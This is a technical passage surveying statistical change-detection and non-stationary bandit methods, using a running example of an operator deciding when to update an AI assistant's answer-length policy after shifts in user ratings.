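An operator who doesn't know what the new conditions will look like can check whether normal conditions could have produced the data by chance. *Separating an Outlier from a Change* (Sargun and Koksal, 2019) bases a test on the fact that when something unlikely happens, it tends to happen in the most likely of the possible ways. Suppose daily scores under normal conditions happen to average at least 0.5 over a long period. Most likely, all the scores were a little high, so that together they look like a sample from a normal distribution with mean 0.5. It is much less likely that a few enormous scores among many ordinary ones raised the average.

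Sanov's theorem makes this precise. Among all distributions with a mean of at least 0.5, the likeliest accident resembles the one with the smallest KL divergence from the normal conditions. Mathematicians call it the information projection, and the method is the information projection test. It has two steps:

1. Check whether the average over a recent window has passed a threshold.
2. If it has, measure the KL divergence between the scores in the window and the likeliest accident, and raise an alarm only if the divergence is large.

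The operator must know the distribution in normal conditions, over a finite set of possible values, and choose a summary, such as the mean, that separates old conditions from new ones. The probabilities of a false alarm and of a missed change in one window fall exponentially as the window grows, as long as the new mean is far enough above the threshold. A version for continuous monitoring has a worst-case delay within a constant factor of the best possible. For short windows, though, the bound on false alarms is not very informative. With 25 observations and only three possible values, it includes a factor of 17,576.

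The test can rule out chance as the cause of a change, but it doesn't show whether the change will last, which is what the operator needs to know. In the running example, it gives a stronger signal for the two-day shock than for the lasting shift. Ignoring sampling error, the shift to 1 has a divergence of 0.125 from the most likely accident with mean 0.5. An eight-day window containing the shock has two scores above 3. The most likely accident would produce such scores 0.6% of the time, but they make up a quarter of the window, so the divergence is at least 0.71.

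Sargun and Koksal applied the test to share prices from 1926 to 2019, and it distinguished the Great Depression and the 2009 financial crisis from other periods with equally low average returns. On an index of oil companies, the average passed the threshold seven times, and the test classified two of these as changes. It classified the 1973 oil embargo as a chance run, which they take as a sign that the test needs tuning. They chose the window and threshold to match the periods they were studying, so these results don't show how well the test would have worked at the time.

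### Temporary phases before a permanent one

Sometimes a short disturbance is the start of a lasting change. When a power line fails, for example, the network passes through several temporary phases before it settles into a new state. *Quickest Change Detection under Transient Dynamics* (Zou, Fellouris and Veeravalli, 2017) studies this case. The operator must know how many phases there are, their order, and the distribution of the data in each, but not how long they last.

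The dynamic CUSUM keeps one sum for each phase. Each day, a phase's sum starts from the largest of zero, its own previous value and the previous sums for earlier phases, then adds the day's evidence for that phase. Evidence from a temporary phase therefore carries over to the next one. The operator raises an alarm when any sum passes the threshold b. In a version that subtracts a small amount for each change of phase, the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b/2. As false alarms become rarer and the phases longer, no other test has a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay.

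Suppose a popular post raises the mean score to 2 for two days, after which it settles at 1 for good. Keeping false alarms 931 days apart takes about log(931) = 6.8 units of evidence. The first phase supplies 2 units a day and the second 0.5, so the delay is roughly

2 + (6.8 − 4)/0.5 = 7.6 days.

If the post instead raised the mean to 4, the first day alone would add about 8 units, and the alarm would usually go off that day.

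In this model, an alarm during a temporary phase counts as a success because a permanent phase always follows. The method therefore suits an operator who knows that a certain kind of spike always leads to a lasting shift. If most spikes fade, these early alarms would lead to unnecessary updates.

### Waiting for confirmation

The simplest protection is to wait and check again. With a confirmation window, the operator notes the first alarm but updates the policy only if the scores are still high some days later. A run rule requires several high scores in a row to trigger an alarm.

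Waiting can help a lot when the change is large. In the break-even example, nine out of ten jumps to 4 fade after two days, and an immediate update loses 7.2 units on average. An operator who waits until the third day, and updates only if the score is still above 2, gains about 8 units on average. Waiting loses two days of benefit when the change is a lasting shift, but it avoids nearly all the unnecessary updates.

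Some detection methods are designed to catch brief changes rather than ignore them. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) look for the rule most likely to raise an alarm within a fixed number of observations after a change begins. The best rule uses evidence from only that many recent observations. In *Online change-point detection for a transient change*, Noonan (2021) explains that if the length of a temporary change is known, the likelihood-ratio test adds up the evidence over a moving window of the same length. A longer window alone doesn't filter out shocks, because a short shock and a lasting shift can produce the same total.

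A run rule filters out most short spikes, but it wastes evidence. Raising an alarm after three scores in a row above 1.245 gives about the same 931 days between false alarms as the ordinary CUSUM. This rule takes 24 days on average to detect the shift to 1, about twice as long as the capped CUSUM with a threshold of 3.7. It also raises an alarm in about 20% of two-day shocks, because an ordinary day just before or after the shock can supply the third high score.

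The difference in detection time is larger for small shifts. If the mean rises only to 0.5, the run rule takes about 108 days to detect the change, the capped CUSUM about 45 and the ordinary CUSUM 38. The run rule is slow because a single low score breaks a run, and low scores remain common after a small shift.

Repeated shocks can trigger the capped CUSUM without triggering the run rule. Suppose two days at 4 alternate with two ordinary days. An ordinary day lowers the capped sum by about 0.53 on average, so the sum doesn't return to zero between shocks and typically passes 3.7 during the third one. The run rule requires three high scores in a row, so it responds only when an ordinary day happens to be high. The CUSUM alarm is useful here because users who want short answers on half of all days have changed their habits, even though no single episode lasts.

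All these rules fail if a shock lasts long enough. A cap of 1 with a threshold of 3.7 gives no guarantee against an update once a shock lasts more than three days, and a confirmation window works only if it is longer than the shock. For example, an operator who waits three days because past shocks lasted two will still update the first time a shock lasts a week.

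## Estimating how long a new regime will last

An operator will mistake a shock for a lasting shift if it outlasts the confirmation window, so the operator needs to know how long shocks usually last. In the running example every shock lasts exactly two days, but some real shocks end overnight and a few go on for a week. The longer a change persists, the more likely it is to be a lasting shift.

The hazard rate, the probability that the current regime ends at the next step, turns this idea into a calculation. For a regime that has reached day n, it is

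H(n) = P(length is exactly n) / P(length is at least n).

If the hazard rate is 0.01 every day, regimes last 100 days on average, and an old regime is no more likely to end tomorrow than a new one. The effect of a one-week holiday has a hazard rate close to 0 for six days and close to 1 on the seventh.

### Tracking the age of the current regime

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, use the hazard rate to estimate when the current regime began. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. From one day to the next, the run length either grows by one or goes back to zero, so each day's probabilities follow from the previous day's in three steps:

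1. For each run length r, predict today's score from the last r scores only, and multiply the probability of r by the likelihood of the score that arrived.
2. Move a share H of each result to run length zero, which means that the next score will be the first of a new regime. The remaining share, 1 − H, goes to run length r + 1.
3. Divide all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Fearnhead and Liu independently derived the same recursion in *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems*. They track the date of the latest change instead of the time since it, and allow any distribution of regime lengths.

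The list of possible run lengths gets longer every day. Adams and MacKay drop the least likely ones once their combined probability is below a small limit, such as 1 in 10,000. Fearnhead and Liu keep the likely ones and a random selection of the rest, chosen to limit the error.

Suppose the operator applies this method to the daily score with a hazard rate of 0.01. The normal mean of 0 is well established, and the means of new regimes are normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation 2. After a score of 4, the probability that a new regime began that day is 73%, and a second score of 4 raises this to 99.8%. If the next two scores are 0, there is a 74% probability that another regime began on the third day. The method accurately describes the shock as a two-day regime between two others, but on the second day it gives the operator no reason to hold back an update.

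### Time since the last change and time until the next

*Bayesian Online Prediction of Change Points* (Agudelo-España, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to predict how much time a regime has left. If the run length is r, the probability that the regime ends after exactly k more observations is the hazard rate at age r + k, multiplied by the probability that the regime survives each step until then. The operator averages this over the possible run lengths.

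If the hazard rate H, the probability that a regime ends in any given period, is constant, then the probability that the regime lasts exactly k more periods before ending is H(1 − H)^k, regardless of how long it has already lasted or the data observed. An operator who assumes one constant rate for all regimes will therefore forecast the same remaining time for a jump that began yesterday as for one that has lasted a month.

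Yet a constant rate is the usual choice. Adams and MacKay fixed one in advance for each of their three tests. They assumed one change per 250 observations for rock measurements and share prices, and one per 1,000 weeks for coal-mine explosions. *BLAST* (2025), which applies the method to images, recommends using any prior knowledge of how changes arise and suggests a constant rate only when there is no such knowledge.

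Agudelo-España and colleagues had medical data in mind, where regimes often have typical lengths. In sleep research, for example, a sound played to a sleeper helps only during the rising part of a slow brain wave, so the equipment has to predict when that part will end. Agudelo-España's team learns the distribution of regime lengths from records in which somebody has marked the changes. An operator could do the same with a log of past jumps in the daily score and the dates they faded.

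### The Twitter flash crash

Outliers in the data also cause the run-length method to detect changes that haven't happened. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones share index fell about 143 points, or 1%, and quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013).

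In *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023) ran two versions of the method on the index's minute-by-minute values for that day. The standard version flagged three false changes, and their robust version flagged none. The paper dates the crash to 17 April, but MPR News reported it on 23 April and KQED gives the same date. The paper's date is probably a mistake, since the events and the size of the fall match the news reports.

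In the usual normal model, the further an observation is from the estimated mean, the more it shifts that mean. Altamirano and colleagues give extreme observations less weight, which limits how much any one of them can change a regime's estimates. Bounded losses serve the same purpose in dividing a record into segments. After a brief crash, the old regime's estimates have barely changed, so they predict the data well again once prices recover.

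In tests on artificial data with 2% outliers, 91% of the changes the robust version reported were real, compared with 60% for the standard version. Both found most of the real changes (88% and 83%). Altamirano and colleagues conclude that robustness caused no delay, although the average delay was 1.6 observations for the robust version and 1.1 for the standard one. With only ten simulated series, that difference could be due to chance. They also set one parameter of the weights using the whole data set, which a live system can't do, but found its exact value made little difference.

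The robust version still detected a lasting collapse. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, both versions detected the change in the prices of Bitcoin and FTX's own token.

Another approach models outliers as a separate state. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (Wendelberger, Gray and colleagues, 2021) applies it to detecting forest clearing in satellite measurements, where a cloud that the filters miss can look like a sudden loss of trees. The method calculates the probability that a reading came from a fixed outlier distribution instead of the current regime, and removes likely outliers before they distort the estimates. This suits clouds, which usually spoil one reading at a time. A shock that lasts several days produces readings that agree with each other, as a new regime would, so the operator still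 has to estimate how long the change will last.

### Regimes that return

The standard run-length method treats each new regime as unrelated to all earlier ones. If users want shorter answers every December, the method has to relearn the December mean each year. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) introduced a model for regimes that come back and applied it to US economic output after the Second World War, with growth and recession as the two states.

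The state is hidden, but the data have a different mean in each state. Fixed transition probabilities give the chance of moving from any state to any other at the next step. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) sets out the filter that estimates the current state by alternating between prediction and correction.

Suppose the daily score has a mean of 0 in the normal state and 1 in a "brief" state, when users want shorter answers. Each day there is a 1% chance of moving from normal to brief and a 5% chance of moving back. If the probability of the brief state was 10% yesterday, the prediction for today is

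0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.104.

Today's score is 2, which is 4.48 times as likely in the brief state as in the normal one. Bayes' rule then gives the corrected probability:

(0.104 × 4.48) / (0.104 × 4.48 + 0.896) = 0.34.

Shiryaev's test makes the same calculation with the chance of moving back set to zero. The filter allows a return, so it also forecasts how long a state will last. If the chance of staying in a state is p at each step, its average length is 1/(1 − p), or 20 days for the brief state. In *What's Real About the Business Cycle?* (Hamilton, 2005), a three-state model of US unemployment gave average lengths of about 34 months for normal growth, 4.5 months for a mild recession and 2 months for a severe one.

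The simple two-state model agrees well with the official dates of US recessions. Those dates imply that the economy grows at 4.5% a year in expansions and that an expansion continues into the next quarter 95% of the time. The model gives very similar figures from the output data alone. Hamilton has published its recession probabilities every quarter since 2005 without revising them, and judges their record excellent. To get this accuracy, he waits for one more quarter of data before estimating each quarter's probability.

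When a regime returns, an operator can reuse an old policy. The operator can save the length instruction that worked in the brief state and restore it when the probability of that state rises. The instruction is already written and much of the testing is done, so the update takes less work and can start earlier.

### Nine shocks for every shift

A state's average duration helps only if the operator knows which state the system is in. On the first day of a large jump, a shock and a shift can look the same. If the operator can't tell which it is, they can use how long the jump has already lasted.

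Suppose the daily score jumps to around 4, high enough for the operator to see clearly each day whether it is still up. Shocks are nine times as common as shifts. A shock has a 0.5 chance of ending each day and a shift has a 0.01 chance, so they last 2 and 100 days on average. (Here "shock" and "shift" are two kinds of change with different typical lengths, and a rare shock may last long enough to repay an update.)

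On day 1 the odds of a shift are 1 to 9. A shift survives to the next day with probability 0.99 and a shock with probability 0.5, so each day that the score stays up multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. On day n they are

(1/9) × 1.98^(n−1).

On day 5, for example, the odds are 15.37/9 = 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71/2.71 = 63%.

A jump's age helps predict how much longer it will last. Transient shocks and lasting shifts each have a constant hazard rate, but the overall rate falls as the jump ages, because a jump that has lasted longer is less likely to be a shock. The chance that the jump will end before the next day is 45% on day 1 and only 4% on day 8.

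### Update now or wait a day

In the break-even example, with a gain of 1 unit a day and costs of 10 units to make an update and 10 to undo it, updating gains 90 units on average for a shift and loses 18 for a shock. These figures are the same on every day that the jump is still up, since with a constant hazard rate the average time remaining never changes. If p is the probability of a shift, updating now earns

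90p − 18(1 − p).

The probability passes the threshold of 1/6 on day 2, when it is 18%. Updating then, as the break-even rule prescribes, would gain 1.5 units on average.

The operator could also wait a day and update only if the score is still up. A shift survives the night 99% of the time and a shock half the time, so waiting earns

0.99 × 90p − 0.5 × 18(1 − p) = 89.1p − 9(1 − p).

| Day | Odds of a shift | Probability of a shift | Average gain from updating now | Average gain from waiting one day |
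|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 10% | −7.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 18% | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 30% | 14.8 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 46% | 32.0 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 1.71 | 63% | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| 6 | 3.38 | 77% | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| 7 | 6.69 | 87% | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| 8 | 13.26 | 93% | 82.4 | 82.2 |

Updating becomes better than waiting on day 8. The odds that the shift will last keep rising while the score stays up, so once updating is better than waiting one more day, it is also better than waiting any longer.

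The switch comes when the odds pass 10, and the costs explain why. Waiting a day gives up 1 unit of benefit. If the change is a shock, there is a 0.5 chance that it ends overnight and saves the operator 20 units, so waiting gains 9 on balance. If it is a shift, there is a 0.01 chance that it ends and saves the 10 units for making the update, so waiting loses 0.9. The operator should update when the odds of a shift exceed 9/0.9 = 10. In general the threshold is

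odds > (a(c + r) − g) / (g − bc),

where a is the hazard rate of shocks, b is the hazard rate of shifts, g is the daily gain, c is the cost of making the update and r is the cost of undoing it.

Before the score jumps, an operator can compare plans by their average gain per jump. The average gain is 0.8 units for updating on day 2, 7.6 on day 5, 8.3 on day 8 and 7.8 on day 15. Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first few days, and after that the exact day matters little. When every shock lasted exactly two days, updating on day 3 gained about 8 units. Here it gains 4.8, because a quarter of shocks are still under way on day 3.

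An update that is easier to make and undo justifies a shorter wait. If the operator has saved the old instruction, so that making the update and undoing it take 2 units each, the odds need to pass only 1.02, which happens on day 5. If undoing the update takes 100 units, as it might for a shared model's weights, the odds need to pass 60, and the best day to update is day 11.

### When the hazard rates are wrong

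The operator's confidence depends heavily on the assumed hazard rate of shocks. Suppose the true rate is 0.25, so shocks last four days on average, but the operator still assumes 0.5. On day 8 the operator calculates a 93% probability of a shift when the correct figure is 44%.

This mistake loses only 1.1 units per jump, since updating on day 8 yields 6.5 units and updating on day 15, now the best day, yields 7.6. An operator who makes the opposite mistake, assuming 0.25 when the true rate is 0.5, will wait until day 15 and lose only 0.4 units. With these numbers, overestimating how long shocks last is safer than underestimating it.

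An operator who considers rates of 0.5 and 0.25 equally likely should average the chances of survival under the two rates rather than use a rate halfway between them. This is because a jump that is still up after a week is evidence for the lower rate as well as for a shift. On day 8, averaging the chances gives a 59% probability that the jump is a shift, and the best day to update is day 12.

The other assumptions have less effect on the timing. If shifts last 20 days on average instead of 100, the best day moves only from day 8 to day 9, although the average gain falls from 8.3 units to 0.6. If shocks are 99 times as common as shifts instead of nine times, the best day moves to day 12. The odds nearly double every day, so even a large error in the starting odds takes only a few days to make up.

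### Shocks with a heavy tail

The odds double like this only because the assumed constant hazard rate makes long shocks extremely rare. Fewer than 1 in 100 would reach day 8. Viral posts and news stories may behave differently, with most fading at once and a few lasting weeks.

Suppose instead that the probability of a shock lasting at least n days is n^(−1.73). The average is still two days, but nearly 3% of shocks now reach day 8. The probability of a shift on day 8 is 79% instead of 93%, and it doesn't pass 90% until around day 15. The longer a shock has lasted, the less likely it is to end on a given day, so one that has reached day 8 will last another 11 or 12 days on average.

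With the heavy tail, the best day to update is still day 8. Long shocks are more common, but updating for one does less harm because the update is useful for longer before the operator has to undo it. The heavy tail does delay the best day when undoing an update is expensive, for example from day 11 to day 16 if it costs 100 units.

### Few past regimes to learn from

An operator has to estimate these rates from past changes, which may be few. If the operator has seen ten jumps, nine of which faded, and started with no opinion about what proportion of jumps last, the chance that the next jump is a lasting shift could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 36%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best day to update would be between day 6 and day 10.

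How long shifts last is even harder to estimate. If the operator has seen only one shift, and it lasted 100 days, the true average could plausibly be as short as 33 days or longer than five years. This uncertainty affects the estimated value of an update far more than the decision about when to make it.

Economists have the same difficulty with recessions. Hamilton's unemployment model used 56 years of monthly data, which contained only a handful of recessions. Lowering or raising the model's monthly chance of staying in normal growth by one standard error would change its estimate of how long normal growth lasts to 26 or 53 months, respectively.

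A model's regimes can also disappear when more data are added. Boldin, in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, fitted the 1989 model to revised output data. He got estimates similar to the original ones only when he used the same years, 1952 to 1984, and started the fitting procedure from particular values. Two other solutions fitted the data better, and neither divided the years into the usual expansions and recessions. When he added later years, the original solution no longer fitted better than nearby parameter values.

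The number of regimes is uncertain too. Hamilton warns that the usual likelihood-ratio test is unreliable for choosing it, because if the extra regime doesn't exist, its transition probabilities have no true value to estimate. An operator with a short record should therefore check whether they would still update the policy after changing the number of regimes or the dates included.

### Knowing the cause

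Knowing the cause can make up for much of this missing history. Hamilton's original model keeps the transition probabilities constant, but later versions let them depend on outside information. Filardo's *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* gives examples such as the strength of the economy and other leading indicators. The assistant's operator might use a calendar, a release schedule or an outage report.

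Suppose the jump to 4 begins on the first day of a ten-day holiday, and the operator knows that holiday effects last at least until the holiday ends. A high score on day 8 is no evidence of a shift, because the holiday would produce it anyway. The probability of a shift stays between 9% and 10% until day 10. An operator who ignored the calendar would put the probability at 93% on day 8 and update the policy with three days of the holiday left. If only one in 20 holiday effects continues into day 11, a high score that day raises the probability to 67%.

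An outage can justify a shorter wait before updating. Suppose another company's service is down and its users have come to the assistant wanting quick answers. If there is a 90% chance each day that the service will be restored and those users will leave, the outage soon becomes an unlikely explanation for a jump that continues. With the same starting odds of 1 to 9, the best day to update is day 4.

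The operator may also have caused the change. Wu and Matteson (2022), in *Trend and Variance Adaptive Bayesian Changepoint Analysis and Local Outlier Scoring*, separate a series into a trend, outliers and noise, and allow an extra jump in the trend on the date of a known intervention. The trend can keep moving afterwards, so the model can also describe a temporary effect. If the operator launched a phone app that morning and considers a lasting shift 95% likely, the odds are 19 to 1, which is above the threshold of 10, so the operator should update on the first day.

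An operator who acts on a wrong explanation loses the protection of waiting. If the app has nothing to do with the jump and the odds are really 1 to 9, updating on the first day loses 7.2 units on average. Before updating, the operator can check whether the requests for shorter answers come mainly from phones.

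## Detecting change when the system's own actions produce the data

Most of the methods so far assume that the operator's decisions don't affect which data arrive. Ratings violate this assumption because users can rate only the answers the assistant gives. If it gives a long answer, nobody can rate the short one it could have given instead. When an assistant learns from ratings, every update therefore also changes what it can learn next.

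### Bandits and regret

The simplest model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit. In each round, a learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that option's reward. An assistant could treat long and short answers as two options and the user's rating as the reward. Reinforcement learning is the wider problem in which a choice also affects the situation the learner faces next, as when a short answer prompts a follow-up question.

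Researchers judge these learners by regret, the reward lost by comparison with the best possible choices. When conditions change, the comparison is with the best option in each round:

regret = sum over all rounds of (mean reward of the best option − mean reward of the chosen option).

If users rate long answers 0.5 points higher on average, each short answer adds 0.5 to the regret. If their preference reverses, each long answer adds to it instead.

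### Why a learner has to keep trying bad options

UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit algorithm, picks the option for which the sum of average reward and an allowance for uncertainty is highest. The allowance shrinks as UCB tries an option more often. While conditions stay the same, the number of times UCB tries a worse option grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If short answers are the worse option, an assistant that gave 74 of them in its first 10,000 answers would give only about six in the next 10,000.

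Suppose users start to prefer short answers after request 10,000, and the assistant needs ten new ratings of short answers to detect the change. If it gets about one such rating every 2,500 requests, this will take about 25,000 more requests. The assistant would detect much sooner that long answers had become worse, because it gives them all the time.

A short shock can do lasting damage. Suppose a two-day fault makes long answers display badly. Their ratings collapse, and the assistant switches to short ones. When the fault ends, long answers are the better choice again, but the assistant has almost stopped giving them, so it has little evidence that the fault is over.

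The remedy is forced exploration, which means trying every option on a schedule, however bad it looks. Suppose the assistant uses the neglected format for a share ε of requests, each wrong choice loses 1 unit, and detecting a change takes n ratings of that format. Over T requests with N changes, the loss is about

εT + Nn/ε,

where εT comes from exploration and Nn/ε from delay. The total is lowest when ε = √(Nn/T). With 100,000 requests, 10 changes and 10 ratings per detection, the best share is 3.2%. Each change then takes about 316 requests to detect, and the total loss is about 6,300 units, half from exploration and half from delay. Four times as many changes would double both the best share and the total loss.

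### The parts of a detection-augmented bandit

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, combine forced exploration with a change detector. Their design has four parts:

1. A base learner, such as UCB, makes most of the choices as if conditions never changed.
2. Forced exploration interrupts it at regular intervals and tries every option once.
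3. A detector monitors the rewards of each option separately.
4. When the detector raises an alarm for any option, a restart deletes the data on all of them and the base learner begins again.

*Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) uses a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test, because an ordinary CUSUM requires knowing the mean rewards before and after a change, and nobody does. For every possible date of a change, the test compares how well two separate means fit the data with how well a single mean fits. It raises an alarm when two means fit better than one by more than a threshold. The threshold rises slowly, as in the paper's version of the CUSUM, to limit the probability of any false alarm during the run.

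The test also limits the probability that detection takes longer than a set time, which grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. But the test needs enough data from before the change to establish a baseline for rewards.

That requirement can be large. For a shift of one standard deviation in a run of 10,000 observations, with a 1% limit on both false alarms and late detections, Huang and Veeravalli's formulas guarantee detection within 141 observations if the operator knows the normal distribution in advance. If the operator doesn't know it, the guarantee is about 1,190 observations, and it holds only if the change comes after about 1,200 normal observations. In their simulations, actual delays were well below this guarantee. Huang and colleagues use a lower threshold in practice.

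### Where the regret comes from

Huang and colleagues prove that total regret is at most the sum of five terms. In the table, T is the number of rounds, N the number of changes, A the number of options and C the largest possible loss from one wrong choice.

| Source of regret | Term in the bound |
|---|---|
| False alarms, with probability δ per option in each regime | C × T × A × (N + 1) × δ |
| Late detections, with probability δ′ per change | C × T × N × δ′ |
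| Relearning in each regime | (N + 1) × R(T/(N + 1)) |
| Wrong choices before each alarm | C × total detection delay |
| Forced exploration in a share α of rounds | C × (αT + (N + 1)A) |

R(n) is the upper bound on the base learner's regret over n rounds of unchanged conditions. The terms for false alarms and late detections contain T because the proof assumes the worst case, in which the learner makes wrong choices for the rest of the run after one such failure. The researchers make these terms negligible by choosing very small values of δ and δ′.

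As in the two-format example, more exploration shortens the delay, and the best amount depends on the number of changes, which the learner doesn't know. Huang and colleagues start with little exploration and increase it after each restart, in proportion to the square root of the number of regimes so far. Total regret then grows no faster than √(A × N × T × log T). They also prove that every learner will, in some conditions, have regret of at least about √(A × N × T). Constants aside, the two bounds differ by a factor of √log T, which is 3.4 for 100,000 rounds.

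The upper bound holds only if every regime lasts long enough for the learner to detect its start and then collect enough data to detect its end. Ignoring constant factors, this takes roughly √(T log T) rounds in a run of T rounds, or about 1,070 when T is 100,000.

### How well it works in simulations

Huang and colleagues simulated runs of 100,000 rounds with five options and rewards between 0 and 1. Changes came at random times, with sizes between 0.1 and 0.4. The table shows the average regret over 2,000 runs. KlUCB is a variant of UCB that tries bad options less often.

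| Method | About 10 changes | About 316 changes | About 3,160 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, no detector | 7,563 | 13,877 | 17,044 |
| klUCB, no detector | 8,541 | 16,292 | 19,556 |
| klUCB with GLR detector and restarts | 972 | 6,191 | 13,247 |

With about 10 changes, the detector found 80% of them and regret was 87% lower than for UCB alone. With about 3,160 changes, regimes averaged only 32 rounds and the detector found fewer than 6% of the changes, but regret was still 22% lower. The proof doesn't cover regimes this short. It also assumes that one missed change ruins the rest of the run, which was too pessimistic. When regimes averaged 1,000 rounds or more, the learner typically missed about two changes in a row before detecting another.

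The evidence for forced exploration is weaker. In 20 runs of 10 million rounds, average regret was 20,729 with forced exploration and 22,260 without it. That difference is smaller than its standard error of about 1,660, so it could easily be due to chance. The detector in these tests also used rewards from the base learner's own choices, and a base learner that has just restarted tries every option many times anyway.

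### The 2026 extension

Real systems often have too many options to try each one regularly. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, check for changes by trying only a small set of options, chosen so that any detectable change alters the reward of at least one. For example, if a system recommends three of 12 items at a time and sees a separate result for each, four recommendations are enough to check all 12.

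Their general bound has the same structure as before. Regret is at most about

(N + 1) × R(T/(N + 1)) + D × √(P × (N + 1) × T),

where P is the number of options in the exploration set and D is the largest gap in mean reward. (The formula omits logarithmic factors, and P is larger if rewards also depend on the user or the situation.) For some kinds of bandit, the result is a large improvement. When rewards depend on an option's features through a fixed curve, as in many models of clicks, the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3) and the new one grows as T^(1/2). For a million rounds, those factors are 10,000 and 1,000.

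The method did well on nine kinds of simulated bandit and nine real datasets, including news clicks, share prices and Covid-19 treatments. But forced exploration again played little part in many of these tests. With ten options to check and 50,000 rounds, the published formula leaves about 165,000 rounds between sets of checks. The learner therefore checked the options only once after each restart, and the detector relied on the base learner's own choices.

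A separate experiment used only the forced checks for detection. It compared checking the options in a fixed order with checking options more often when their rewards seemed to be changing. In runs of a million rounds, the second method reduced the average delay for detected changes from 7,482 rounds to 3,288, and regret by 13%. In runs of 50,000 rounds, it shortened the delay but didn't reduce regret.

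Restarts suit slow drift better than fast drift. In two of three tests where conditions changed steadily, a method that gradually discounts old data had lower regret than restarts once the daily change was large enough. When the change was small, its regret was up to 7.3 times as high.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also report an error in the published proof for MASTER, an earlier general method. MASTER detects changes by checking whether the base learner does worse than its guarantee. According to Huang and colleagues, this test can't raise an alarm in runs of realistic length, because it would need at least 143 billion rounds.

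### What a restart after a shock throws away

A restart deletes what the learner knew about every option. Much of that knowledge is out of date after a lasting shift, but after a shock it would have become accurate again within days. Without a restart, the assistant that had given 74 short answers in 10,000 requests would have needed only six more in the next 10,000. If a shock causes a restart, the assistant will need about 74 again, or about 68 extra wrong choices after the shock has ended. The end of the shock may also trigger a second restart, which deletes whatever the assistant learned during the shock.

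The theory gives little weight to this loss because it assumes that every regime is new, so old data have no further value and deleting them does no harm. It also assumes that regimes last long enough for the learner to make up its losses from relearning, whereas a two-day shock may end before relearning is complete. Finally, regret compares the learner with the best option in each round, so the ideal learner would switch at the start of the shock and back at the end without penalty. The break-even rule counted both of those updates as losses to the operator.

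The bounds count a shock as two changes, one when it starts and one when it ends. They grow with √(N + 1), where N is the number of changes, so nine shocks and one lasting shift (19 changes) give a bound about 3.2 times as high as the shift alone. Such a bound is the same for nine shocks as for 18 lasting shifts, even though most of the data deleted because of the shocks would soon have been useful again.

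*A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures excess regret by comparing its learner with an ideal one that uses the same base learner and restarts at every true change. That ideal learner would also restart at both ends of a shock, so none of the loss from relearning afterwards counts as excess regret.

Their model does offer another way to treat shocks. In a restless bandit, each option moves between states by itself, and its rewards depend on its current state. For example, a web service that the assistant calls might alternate between busy and idle. The long-run average reward stays the same as the state changes, and Li and colleagues want the detector to respond only when that average changes. They warn that a detector can easily mistake an ordinary change of state for a lasting shift.

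An operator could treat frequent short shocks as states of this kind. The bound on excess regret then grows with the square root of the time an option takes to settle into its long-run pattern, so shocks that last four times as long could double the bound. A simpler protection is to save the learner's data before a restart and restore them if the old conditions return, as with an old length instruction.

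### What missed changes do to later estimates

If a learner ignores a change that turns out to last, its later estimates mix old and new data. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies this in a simpler problem, where the learner sees every observation and only has to track the mean. Suppose the daily score has a mean of 0 for 50 days and then 1 for 50 days, and the learner misses the rise. Its estimate of the mean is now about 0.5. If the true mean then falls back to 0, it has dropped by 1, but it is only 0.5 below the learner's estimate. A shift half as large provides only a quarter as much evidence per score, so the learner may miss this change too, and the errors can accumulate.

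Anytime Tracking CUSUM (ATC) uses the average of all scores since its last restart as its prediction. Each day, it compares the average before and after every possible change date. It restarts if the largest difference, adjusted for noise and the amount of data, passes a threshold that rises slowly as data accumulate.

ATC is not designed to detect every change, because missing a small or brief one adds little error. Gafni's team proves that missed changes do limited damage to later detection, since a change that could badly distort the average would normally have triggered an alarm. The total squared error grows at most in proportion to the number of regimes times log T, plus an amount for each change that depends on the largest jump. This bound holds without any minimum size or spacing of changes, and no method can do much better in the worst case.

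In the running example, ATC would ignore many shocks but respond slowly to shifts. Suppose it has 100 normal days on record and a 5% limit on false alarms. The two-day shock would raise its statistic to 5.6 on average, just below the threshold of 6.1, so about two in three such shocks would pass without a restart. A missed shock would raise the long-run average by only 0.08. For the lasting shift to 1, the average evidence would take about 67 days to reach the threshold. The CUSUM took about ten days because it was given both means in advance. With only ten normal days on record, the shock would usually cause a restart, because the statistic would be 5.2, above the threshold of 4.9.

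Gafni and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations at each of several lengths, with five changes per run, and regret grew in proportion to the logarithm of the run's length, as predicted. In one run they show in detail, ATC missed the second and third changes but still detected a later one. On records of processor use from Amazon's cloud service, ATC's total error was lower than that of fixed-window or gradually discounted averages, even though the researchers had tuned those averages to the data. A bandit would need forced exploration to collect such a complete record for every option.

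### Keeping the data that are still accurate

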